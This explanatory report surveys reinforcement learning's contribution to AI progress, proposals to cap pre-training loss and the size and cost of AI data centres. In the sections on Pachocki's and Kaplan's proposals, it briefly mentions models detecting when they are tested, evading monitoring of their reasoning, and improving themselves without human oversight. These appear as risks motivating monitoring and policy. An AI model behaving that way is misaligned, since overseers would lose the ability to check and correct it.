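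Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5 per cent of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. Its average success on a single attempt has risen from 5 to 45 per cent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only one. On this view, reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable but loses some rare ones.

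*ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), however, reported that much longer training does let models solve more problems, even when they are allowed many attempts. Cheng and colleagues, at Berkeley, found both gains and losses with many attempts. After training, their Qwen model did better on the first attempt at problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but worse when allowed 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, its score rose from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent with 1,024. Gains with many attempts mostly appeared where the base model had been weak.

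The Berkeley team also compared the methods the two models used in 16 attempts at each of 240 questions. The base model used an average of 3.24 different methods per question, and the trained model used 2.66. But 12.7 per cent of the trained model's solutions used a method that the base model did not use in its 16 attempts at the same question. On one programming question, the base model compared every pair of positions directly in all 16 attempts, while the trained model used a faster binary search in 11 of its 16.

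This isn't strong evidence of new abilities, because 16 attempts are a small sample. A method the base model used in 2 per cent of attempts would be missing from 72 per cent of such samples. Cheng and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified mathematical model, shifting probability among existing strategies can by itself raise or lower pass@k. So even the rise on BoxNet is compatible with Yue's view.

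Some of the base models' successes in mathematics at large values of k may be luck. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 per cent of the time. Wen and colleagues have shown that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison.

The chess study avoids this difficulty because researchers can directly read the probability the model gives to every legal move. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5 per cent probability into the model's top three, but it also often strengthened an incorrect move that the model already preferred. Which side of the dispute these results support depends on whether a move with a probability of, for example, 1 per cent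 counts as an existing ability.

I doubt that the question has a sharper answer than that.

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking no solution is entirely new to it. In practice, though, greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a job takes 20 steps in a row, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90 to 99 per cent raises the share of jobs it finishes from 12 to 82 per cent.

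Cai and colleagues tested how to deliberately extend the range of problems a model can solve. Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. They then ran three rounds of a different method. In each round, they found problems at the edge of the model's ability, fine-tuned it on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of them, and continued with reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. The gain depended on the worked solutions, which the model learned from by next-token prediction, as in pre-training.

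### How far the gains can be predicted

A laboratory that plans to spend as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training would like a scaling law for it. Researchers often fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, defined by a starting score, a ceiling, a midpoint and a steepness. In the middle of the curve, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same number of points. Microsoft AI reports gains of this kind over thousands of steps, and Meta reports them for both pass@1 and pass@16 on Muse Spark's training tasks.

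The straight line can't continue for ever, because no score can exceed 100 per cent, and early results don't show where it will bend. Cheng and colleagues fitted both shapes to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, which took nearly twice the compute. Both shapes fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included programming levelled off. The predictions were good for mathematics and much less reliable for programming and planning.

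Doubling the compute is a modest test compared with pre-training, where developers predict runs many times larger than the ones they fitted. Interconnects' *How to scale RL* similarly argues that the S-curve predicts the end of a run from its beginning, for one particular starting model, and falls far short of the scaling laws for pre-training. One reason is that the model learns from its own attempts, so the training data change as it does. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning in general, even argues that no scaling law exists for arbitrary tasks.

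There is also a dispute about how much compute further gains will require. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published benchmark charts to compare more training with longer reasoning when the model is used. By his reading, it takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. In the web version, *How well does RL scale*, he estimates that a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more compute for reinforcement learning. He argues that the early gains were feasible only because companies started with almost no reinforcement learning compute.

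The figure of a million is a product of several rough estimates, and a small change in any of them would change it greatly. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* objects that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning, and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. Both objections seem right, but reinforcement learning can still grow quickly from a small share of the compute only once.

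### Reinforcement learning as the main source of gains

In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel wrote that major gains in capability were coming from more compute for reinforcement learning. Their main evidence is that OpenAI, by their account, used one old base model for 18 months. OpenAI's flat loss over the same period supports the general point.

They also argue that reinforcement learning has plenty of room to grow, because developers can create new tasks. One public project started with 450,000 proposed changes to open-source software and kept the 21,336 whose results a program could check. DeepSeek used 24,667 such programming tasks for its V3.2 model. More than 35 companies sell practice environments, including copies of websites at about $20,000 each, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these. But creating tasks takes a lot of work, because people have to build most of them from scratch,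 whereas pre-training could draw on the whole internet.

OpenAI's progress doesn't show how much a better base model would have added. Suppose a weak base model scores 10 points and a strong one 20, and reinforcement learning raises those scores to 40 and 70. Reinforcement learning adds 30 points to the weak model or 50 to the strong one, which is at least half of the total gain of 60 points from 10 to 70. However, the better base model adds 30 points with reinforcement learning and only 10 without it. The numbers are invented, but the chess results follow this pattern, and Kourabi and Patel themselves expected OpenAI to progress faster once it had fixed its pre-training.

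Some abilities also seem to depend mainly on the base model. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., OpenAI, November 2026) found that the ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pre-training.

Little is known about how the leading laboratories divide their compute between pre-training and post-training. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Alibaba's Qwen team was using about 5 per cent as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, similar to their estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They believe other Western laboratories used more for post-training, but give no figures. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published the split for their 2026 models, so claims that reinforcement learning now takes half or more of the compute in a frontier run are guesses.

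The boundary between the stages is also becoming less clear. According to Kourabi and Patel, developers save the attempts that models make during reinforcement learning and use them in mid-training, where the next model learns to predict them like any other text. They expect OpenAI to use 5 trillion to 10 trillion tokens in mid-training. The same attempts therefore use reinforcement learning compute when they are generated and pre-training compute when the next model trains on them.

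Even if companies published the share of compute they spend on reinforcement learning, two with the same share could differ greatly in how much their models learned from it. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divides the compute for small runs into generating attempts, updating the model and grading. With simple automatic checks, the best runs spent about 72 per cent on updates. When a second model graded the reasoning, that fell to about 44 per cent, because the grader used some of the compute. These runs made only two attempts per problem and adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so the split in frontier runs is probably quite different.

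## How much progress would continue if pre-training stood still

It may be impossible to divide the credit for a finished model between pre-training and reinforcement learning, but we can ask what would happen if AI companies stopped lowering the loss of their base models and carried on with everything else. Nobody has deliberately run that experiment. However, some models have nearly the same loss and very different abilities, and most of the models OpenAI released in 2025 had a loss barely lower than GPT-4's.

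The question became practical when Pachocki proposed common limits on loss. If most progress would continue anyway, such limits would slow AI much less than their supporters hope.

### Open models with the same loss

The only direct estimate comes from Ivanov's study of 19 open-weight models, which he published on 30 November 2026. He took every reasoning model with both an ECI score and an available base model, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine. The models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He then fitted a formula of this kind to their scores:

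ECI score = a + b × loss of the base model + c × release date

A model scored an estimated 6.9 points higher on the ECI than one released a year earlier with the same loss. This yearly gain, c, has a 95 per cent interval from 4.8 to 9.0 points, and the estimate is slightly less than the difference between o1 and GPT-5. Loss and release date together explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores.

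To compare this with the normal pace, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method to the best open-weight reasoning models and found that the top score rose by 13.3 points a year. The 6.9 points is 52 per cent of that pace, with an interval from 35 to 75 per cent. If the estimate holds generally, progress that normally takes a year would take about 23 months with pre-training frozen (16 to 34 months across the interval).

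The result hardly changed when he measured loss on different kinds of text. It changed more when he used only one company's models, but 52 per cent stayed within the margin of error in every version he tried.

The date in the formula stands in for everything that improved over those 18 months apart from the loss. Reinforcement learning is probably the largest part, but models may also have written longer answers, and developers may have aimed more of their training at the benchmarks in the index. Pre-training may also account for some of the improvement, because two base models can predict text equally well overall while one has seen far more worked mathematics, and that one will probably gain more from reinforcement learning. Better pre-training methods also let developers reach the same loss with a smaller network, so each attempt in reinforcement learning takes less compute.

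Another weakness is that the formula adds the two effects, so a year of other progress is worth 6.9 points whether the base model is weak or strong. In the chess experiments, reinforcement learning produced larger gains in models with better pre-training. If the same is true of language models, a company stuck with one base model would probably make smaller gains each year.

Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, especially if post-training and longer reasoning became the only ways left to improve them. It could be too low, because companies that could no longer improve their base models would move people and chips to post-training, and progress might continue at well over half speed. It could also be too high, because developers of open models can train on the answers of stronger closed ones. Where they did, part of their progress at a fixed loss came from someone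 else's pre-training, and that part would run out if everyone's pre-training stood still.

### Closed models with the same loss

The figures for closed models in Kaplan's reply to Pachocki suggest a higher share. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists them with scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI. For these models, AECI scores are close to Epoch AI's.

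| Model | Released | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Nearly equal for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | October 2024 | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 140 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

OpenAI gained 22 points in the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic gained 10 points in eight months. These rates, about 24 and 15 points a year, are both above the 14 points a year by which the industry's best score has risen since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. But both periods include the switch to reasoning models, which a company can make only once, so these rates don't show that progress would continue at the same pace if pre-training stood still.

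Starting after the switch gives a fairer estimate. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024 and GPT-5.2 in December 2025, with nearly the same loss. Epoch AI scores them at 142.7 and 153.3, a gain of 10.6 points in a year, which is about three-quarters of the industry's usual pace. That pace is probably too high for a freeze that started now, because reinforcement learning was then growing from a small share of the compute and can't do that again.

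OpenAI's loss then began to fall. Don't Worry About the Vase dates the improvement to GPT-5.3, in February 2026. If pre-training matters as much as Ivanov's estimate implies, OpenAI's scores should have risen at least 6 points a year faster from then on than in 2025. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July, they rose by 7.8 points in seven months, or 13.5 a year, which is about 3 points a year faster than in 2025. The difference between 3 and 6 is well within the noise. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for GPT-5.6 Sol's score alone means the annual rate could be anywhere from 9 to 19 points.

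GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o with a better base model, while o1 scored 15.5 points more with the same pre-training loss. It would be most useful to know how GPT-4.5 would have scored after o1's training. A score of 152.5, which is 25.5 points above GPT-4o, would mean that the two gains add up. A much higher score would mean that freezing the base model also limits the gains from reinforcement learning, and a lower one would mean that the two stages partly improve the same abilities.

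### When the two companies sped up

Epoch AI's analysis of the speed-up in 2024 covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 set a new best score. Epoch AI fitted two joined straight lines to those 17 scores and found that progress rose from 8.3 points a year to 15.5, with the break in April 2024. The 90 per cent interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so progress clearly sped up but did not necessarily double. Two lines also fitted the data better than a single line in 80 to 90 per cent of resampled datasets, depending on the criterion. Epoch AI did not test smooth exponential growth, which would need no break.

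People often attribute the break to reasoning models, although the estimated interval for its date ends in August 2024 and the first such model, o1-preview, appeared that September. The method may have dated the break too early. It fits two lines that have to meet, so it can't show a sudden jump, and a jump in September would shift the estimated break to an earlier date. When Epoch AI returned to the question in April 2026, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit three of its four measures best. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast.

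The two lines can't reliably show how much progress would continue without better pre-training. Models without reasoning improved by 6 points a year and reasoning models by 14, so subtracting one from the other would attribute 8 of the 14 points, or 57 per cent, to something other than pre-training. This is close to Ivanov's figure, but the agreement is probably a coincidence, because the 6 points include improvements in ordinary fine-tuning and the 14 include better base models at Google and Anthropic. Epoch AI also says that heavier use of reinforcement learning, written reasoning and more spending on inference arrived within a few months of each other and are hard to separate.

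Three of its measures also consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning is easiest. If pre-training stood still, progress would probably continue fastest on these tasks. The index could then keep rising while models barely improved at tasks such as judging whether an essay is good.

Epoch AI's newer scores fit fairly well with nostalgebraist's argument that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025. Anthropic's best models gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Opus 4.1 in August 2025. After that they gained between 18 and 21 a year, depending on whether the period ends with Fable 5 in June 2026 or Opus 5 in July. OpenAI's rate rose more, from about 2 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-4o to more than 15 between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, although the move to reasoning models accounts for much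 of the increase.

If nostalgebraist is right, the cause was probably something each company did at a different time, because faster chips or help from AI in research should have sped up both at around the same date. Better pre-training can't have been the cause at OpenAI, because its loss was flat. The cause at Anthropic is less clear. The company released a reasoning model in February 2025, well before its break, so the arrival of reasoning alone can't explain the timing. It may have scaled up reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, but its loss was falling too, and the scores don't show which mattered more.

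This makes the continued progress look less secure. Two one-time changes, a year and a half apart, could keep the industry's progress fast and steady for two years even if no company had found a lasting source of faster progress. A laboratory that froze its base model after making the change might keep the higher rate for a while, but would then need something new.

### How much of the gain users pay for each time

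A company can spread the cost of training over every later use of the model, but it pays for longer reasoning each time. If progress without better pre-training came mainly from models writing more tokens, the models would become more and more expensive to use.

Ord argued in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) that this was already the case. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. By Kaplan's figures the two have nearly the same loss, so better prediction contributed little to the gain Ord was dividing up.

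He plotted the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it wrote. On a logarithmic scale, the points fall roughly on a straight line. He then measured how far the older model lay below that line at its own, much shorter, output length. That distance is the gain from reinforcement learning at equal output length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing more tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from writing more (points) | Share from writing more |
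|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On the first of these benchmarks, the longest answers were 30 times as long as the older model's. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had earlier estimated that longer reasoning accounted for about half of the improvement. They compared the older model with the new one after switching off the new model's reasoning, but the new model still wrote about twice as much. Ord's method corrects for that difference.

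The 92 per cent is somewhat inflated, because scores cannot rise above 100 per cent and so the line must bend. Ord says that if a curve is used instead, the gain from writing more is still much the larger one. But he looked at only one pair of models, and dividing the gain this way can mislead. Telling the older model to write 30 times as much would probably not have brought the extra 28 points, because it hadn't learned to use the extra length. Reinforcement learning made the longer reasoning useful, even if the user pays for it.

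Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a rising cost per job need not mean AI is getting more expensive relative to human labour. Suppose a model does a job for $5 that would take a person an hour and cost $100, and its successor does a four-hour job for $20. The cost per job has quadrupled, but it is still 5 per cent of what a person would charge, and the same could happen again with a two-day job. If the successor instead spent $50 to do the one-hour job more reliably, it would cost half as much as a person, leaving much less room for further increases.

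Redwood Research reserves the term "inference scaling" for this second case, and suspects that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind. It thinks some results, such as the gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, probably did rely on much more inference relative to human cost. The distinction is useful, but the essay's charts use invented data, so its claim about 2025 is an educated guess. A good test, suggested by a reader, would be to check whether the cost of inference doubles faster than the length of task that models can complete.

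The distinction doesn't refute Ord's result, because both models answered the same benchmark questions. Using thirty times as many tokens on the same problem is inference scaling by Redwood Research's definition too. But the increase started from very few tokens. At GPT-5.5's price of $30 per million tokens, lengthening an answer from 300 tokens to 9,000 raises its cost from about 1 cent to 27 cents, still far less than a person would charge. Another thirtyfold increase would raise the cost to $8, and one more to $243. Companies could therefore afford one or two large increases, and Ord's argument becomes strong only after that.

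There are also signs that longer reasoning can't fully replace a better trained model. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds that matching a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 25 times as much inference compute. At the same rate, matching a hundredfold increase would take about 630 times as much. In every period covered, scores also stop improving beyond a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at any level of inference compute. Extra inference is the least effective substitute on long and difficult tasks, where larger models get more out of each token. Training compute includes reinforcement learning, so this isn't purely a comparison of pre-training, but it suggests that the inference compute needed to make up for a frozen base model would rise quickly.

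Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of task, in human time, that a model can complete without written reasoning. This horizon grew about half as fast as the usual one for software tasks, which doubled every 182 days in the study used for comparison. The two trends separated after GPT-4, and Redwood Research concludes that most gains in capability since then have come from written reasoning. If pre-training stood still, progress in unwritten reasoning, which OpenAI found closely tracks pre-training, would probably slow most, while the faster trend in software tasks might continue for some time.

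### Pachocki's common limits

Pachocki proposes that AI developers promise not to cross a first limit, based on loss and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Further limits would follow. His example of a milestone, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects current methods of checking models to work less well as loss falls, and models to become better at detecting when they are being tested.

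His case depends on pre-training being very important. He writes that surprising new abilities emerge mainly through progress in compression. If so, a limit on loss would hold back the most dangerous surprises even if other progress continued. Unlike a limit on training compute, it would not become weaker each year as methods improved.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. Losses are hard to compare between laboratories, and loss is detached from the kind of evaluation that a company can use to decide what to do. Loss also doesn't reflect advances outside pre-training, and nobody knows its minimum.

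Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If one company used 30 per cent more tokens than an equally good rival, its loss would be 0.69 when the rival's was 0.90, and a simple limit of 0.70 would stop only the first company. OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was easy. Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, agree that an outside body could make a shared test fairly easily.

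They also aren't much troubled that the minimum loss is unknown or that loss hasn't been linked to practical evaluations. Both problems make it hard to decide where to set a limit, but they think companies should slow down now, so they would set it at the current loss. The minimum matters more to someone who would rather wait, because if the last small falls in loss bring very large gains, as Pachocki suspects, a limit set slightly too low might have no effect until it was too late.

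### What the critics assume about pre-training

The main objection to limiting loss is that loss doesn't capture progress outside pre-training, and Ivanov's estimate bears more directly on this objection than on the others. Don't Worry About the Vase says that loss misses "at least half the picture". Kaplan's first drawback is the same, and his figures for o3 and GPT-4.5 illustrate it. Under a limit of 0.89, OpenAI could have released o3 but not GPT-4.5, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

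The second drawback, according to oaoage, is that a company can move its loss by changing how it trains a model or formats the test, even if it isn't trying to cheat. Microsoft AI, for example, made unusually large adjustments late in pre-training to improve the finished model, which probably left the loss slightly higher than it could have been. Under a limit, every company would have a reason to look for such choices.

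Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. Its loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would catch that easily. Larsen and colleagues worry more about unclear cases, such as a company that starts training models to predict several tokens at once. They would have auditors read the training code and data, and train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. Companies would have a reason to evade the limit only if better pre-training still helped.

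The third drawback Kaplan gives is that a limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan wants above all to avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, and a company could get closer to that through reinforcement learning while its models' loss stayed the same. This assumes that reinforcement learning can largely replace pre-training. If reinforcement learning depends on better base models as much as the chess results suggest, a limit would slow it down too, and moving more compute into it would bring smaller and smaller gains.

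On the other hand, models might be easier to oversee if pre-training stood still. Progress through longer written reasoning leaves something for a monitor to read, whereas better pre-training lets models do more without writing it down. But reinforcement learning can also teach models habits that nobody intended, and there is no good evidence on which effect would be larger.

Kaplan would combine loss with measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would catch a model like o3, but they would be harder to agree on than loss, because a capability score depends on which tests it includes and how much the company spends on each answer. Kaplan also intends to share data with OpenAI and others.

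Larsen and colleagues go further than Kaplan in finding it plausible that post-training alone could turn an existing base model into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build more capable systems despite the limit. Pre-training could have been essential up to GPT-6 and still not be needed for the next step. Ivanov's average over 18 months can't rule this out, since it is weak evidence about any particular threshold.

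Their other large worry is that capabilities could jump once the limit ends. Researchers would keep finding better pre-training methods even if no company could fully use them. Under Ivanov's estimates, two years at 6.9 points a year instead of 13.3 would leave models about 13 points behind, roughly the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to o1. If someone broke the agreement or stole the methods, much of that gap might close within months. This objection depends on pre-training mattering a lot, which is in some tension with the complaint that a limit would hardly slow anything down. Both can be partly true if pre-training accounts for about half of progress. Zach Stein-Perlman raises both objections in a comment on Davidmanheim's post and adds that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

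Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, even in its simplest form, as long as a reasonable outside body settles disputes. They argue that a delay is harmful only if the later catch-up does more damage than the extra time does good, and that a proposal that leaves some progress unrestricted is incomplete but not bad. They prefer other ways of slowing AI down, and would like this one much more if it also restricted research into better pre-training methods.

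## How large the AI data centres are and what they cost

People often confuse three very different sums quoted for AI data centres. A single large site costs tens of billions of dollars, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, costs about $31 billion. Abilene is the largest finished site in Stargate, a programme of seven American sites with a headline price of $500 billion, about sixteen times the cost of Abilene alone. Four companies together expect their capital spending, which is everything they pay for buildings and equipment in a year, to reach at least $720 billion in 2026.

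### The largest sites running in late 2026

A data centre's size is usually measured by its electrical power. IT power is what the computing equipment can draw. Facility power also includes cooling and lighting, and is typically 20 to 50 per cent higher. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to estimate both from satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, and the fans and chillers that remove it usually stand outside the building, where analysts can count them. Epoch AI checks the results against permits and company statements, and thinks about 80 per cent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

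Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first with 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power, followed by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 MW and Abilene with 824 MW. Epoch AI's database now lists Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, which makes it the largest. The table uses the database figures and shows computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. Costs marked "about" are the power multiplied by Epoch AI's standard cost per megawatt.

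| Site | Main users | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | About $47 billion |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million | $39.3 billion |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1.02 million | $31.2 billion |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 MW | 0.77 million | About $26 billion |
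| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft, OpenAI | 636 MW | 0.77 million | About $24 billion |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but a fifth less computing capacity, probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips, which do less work per watt. Even Colossus 2 has only 8 per cent of the 15.7 gigawatts (GW) at the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Epoch thinks those sites hold a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity.

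Forecasts for these sites have been somewhat optimistic. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that five sites would pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. By the table's figures, Colossus 2, New Carlisle and Abilene have passed 1 GW, though Abilene did so only around the start of November. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta probably haven't.

### No $100 billion site exists yet

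Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana are the best-known data centres on the $100 billion scale. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Fairwater would cost more than $100 billion. It now estimates that both sites will cost less than that, and most of what they will contain is still only planned.

| Site | IT power now | Planned IT power | Planned total cost | Expected completion |
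|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | $85.7 billion | Second quarter of 2028 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | None | 2,064 MW | $78.2 billion | Fourth quarter of 2029 |
| New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | About $73 billion | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | None in April 2026 | 1,750 MW | About $66 billion | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion | First quarter of 2027 |

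The first building at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin cost $14 billion and began operating in April 2026. Epoch AI expects the second to follow in February 2027 (*Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, 2026). The other two-thirds of the site's planned power depends on nine more buildings, and in May 2026 Microsoft's contractors were still levelling the ground for them. In estimating when the site will be complete, Epoch AI assumes that these nine will take two years to build. A year ago, it expected the whole site to be ready by September 2027.

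Satellite images from September 2026 show three finished buildings at Meta's Hyperion data centre and several more well advanced. But the timeline in Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) shows no computing there until the end of 2028, when the local utility expects to finish two gas-fired power plants. The rest of the site cannot start running until a third plant is ready in 2029.

Fairwater's estimated cost fell below $100 billion mainly because Epoch AI lowered its price per gigawatt from $44 billion to $38 billion. At the old price, the current plan would still cost $99.6 billion. The power estimate could also be wrong, and an error of a factor of 1.4 in either direction would put the cost at $61 billion or $120 billion. Fairwater may therefore end up costing $100 billion, but it would be wrong to describe it as an existing $100 billion site.

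Press figures for Hyperion are much higher. The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* reports that the campus is projected to cost more than $200 billion and will need ten gas-fired plants producing over 7 GW. The nine buildings in Epoch AI's estimate could use only a fraction of that power, so the article probably describes a larger campus that Meta might eventually build. At about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power, 7 GW would cost about $210 billion, which is close to the press figure.

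### Rapid growth and an expected pause

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3 times a year. The trend is based on only ten record-holders. When the researchers varied the estimates within their likely errors, most of the growth rates fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. The record for power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Cost mostly follows power. If it also doubled every ten months, the record cost would rise from about $47 billion in late 2026 to $100 billion around the autumn of 2027, but none of the sites in the table of plans will have reached that cost by then.

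Epoch AI expected a pause for this reason. In June, it expected no site to have much more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a return to the trend around the end of that year, when Hyperion and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, were due to open.

Colossus 2 has meanwhile grown to nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents, almost exactly on the trend, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects 1.8 million for early 2027. However, the return to the trend looks less likely than it did in June. On 30 October, Epoch AI cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million (*AI data centers updates*), and Hyperion has slipped by about a year. The trend would require more than 5 million at a single site at the start of 2028. Fairwater should reach 4.5 million that May, when the trend would be at about 8 million. Even if every builder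 keeps to the current dates, the largest site will therefore probably grow more slowly than it has since 2024.

### What a gigawatt costs

Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power consists of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works such as electrical substations. It is an average, so it doesn't reflect the chips at a particular site or the price their owner negotiated.

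Published estimates of the cost per gigawatt range from about $30 billion to $50 billion or more, partly because some use IT power and others use facility power. New Carlisle has 1,037 MW of IT power. Epoch AI normally adds 20 per cent for an Amazon site, which gives a facility power of about 1,244 MW. The site's cost of $39.3 billion is therefore $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $32 billion per gigawatt of facility power. The second figure would be lower for sites with less efficient cooling.

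The estimates also assume different chips. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that analysts at Bernstein arrived at $35 billion per gigawatt by pricing cabinets of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at $5.9 million each, of which $3.4 million was for computing hardware. Nvidia had estimated $50 billion to $60 billion, and Bernstein suggested that this assumed later, more expensive generations of chips. For one of these, Vera Rubin, the manufacturer Foxconn estimated up to $47 billion. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports that Foxconn's estimate assumes 3,557 cabinets at about $9.1 million each, which comes to $32 billion before the building. Nvidia sells the chips and has an interest in a high figure, but the rising price of a cabinet suggests that its range may be realistic for sites that open in 2028.

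Epoch AI's model of a typical data centre assumes that the site buys all its electricity from the grid, so a developer that builds its own gas plant will probably pay more.

The same model converts these sums into a yearly cost of about $8.5 billion for each gigawatt of IT power. Most of this is for chips, because they become obsolete quickly. To recover the cost of servers and networking with a normal return, the owner must earn about 24 per cent of their price every year, compared with 13 per cent for buildings. Electricity costs only about $0.6 billion a year, or 7 per cent of the total, at the model's price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The life of the chips matters far more than the price of electricity. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the yearly cost would rise to about $13 billion.

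### Stargate site by site

Stargate is a joint effort by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. OpenAI will use all the sites. SoftBank will own the hardware in Milam County and Lordstown, and Oracle will own it everywhere else. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) surveyed the American sites in April. The table gives its figures for facility power, with an updated figure for Abilene.

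| Site | Planned power | Expected completion | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Reached full size around 1 November 2026 | Running |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 | Roof going onto the first of ten buildings |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 | Frame and roof of the first building |
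| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 | Foundations |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 | Foundations of the first building |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some cleared land beside a server factory |

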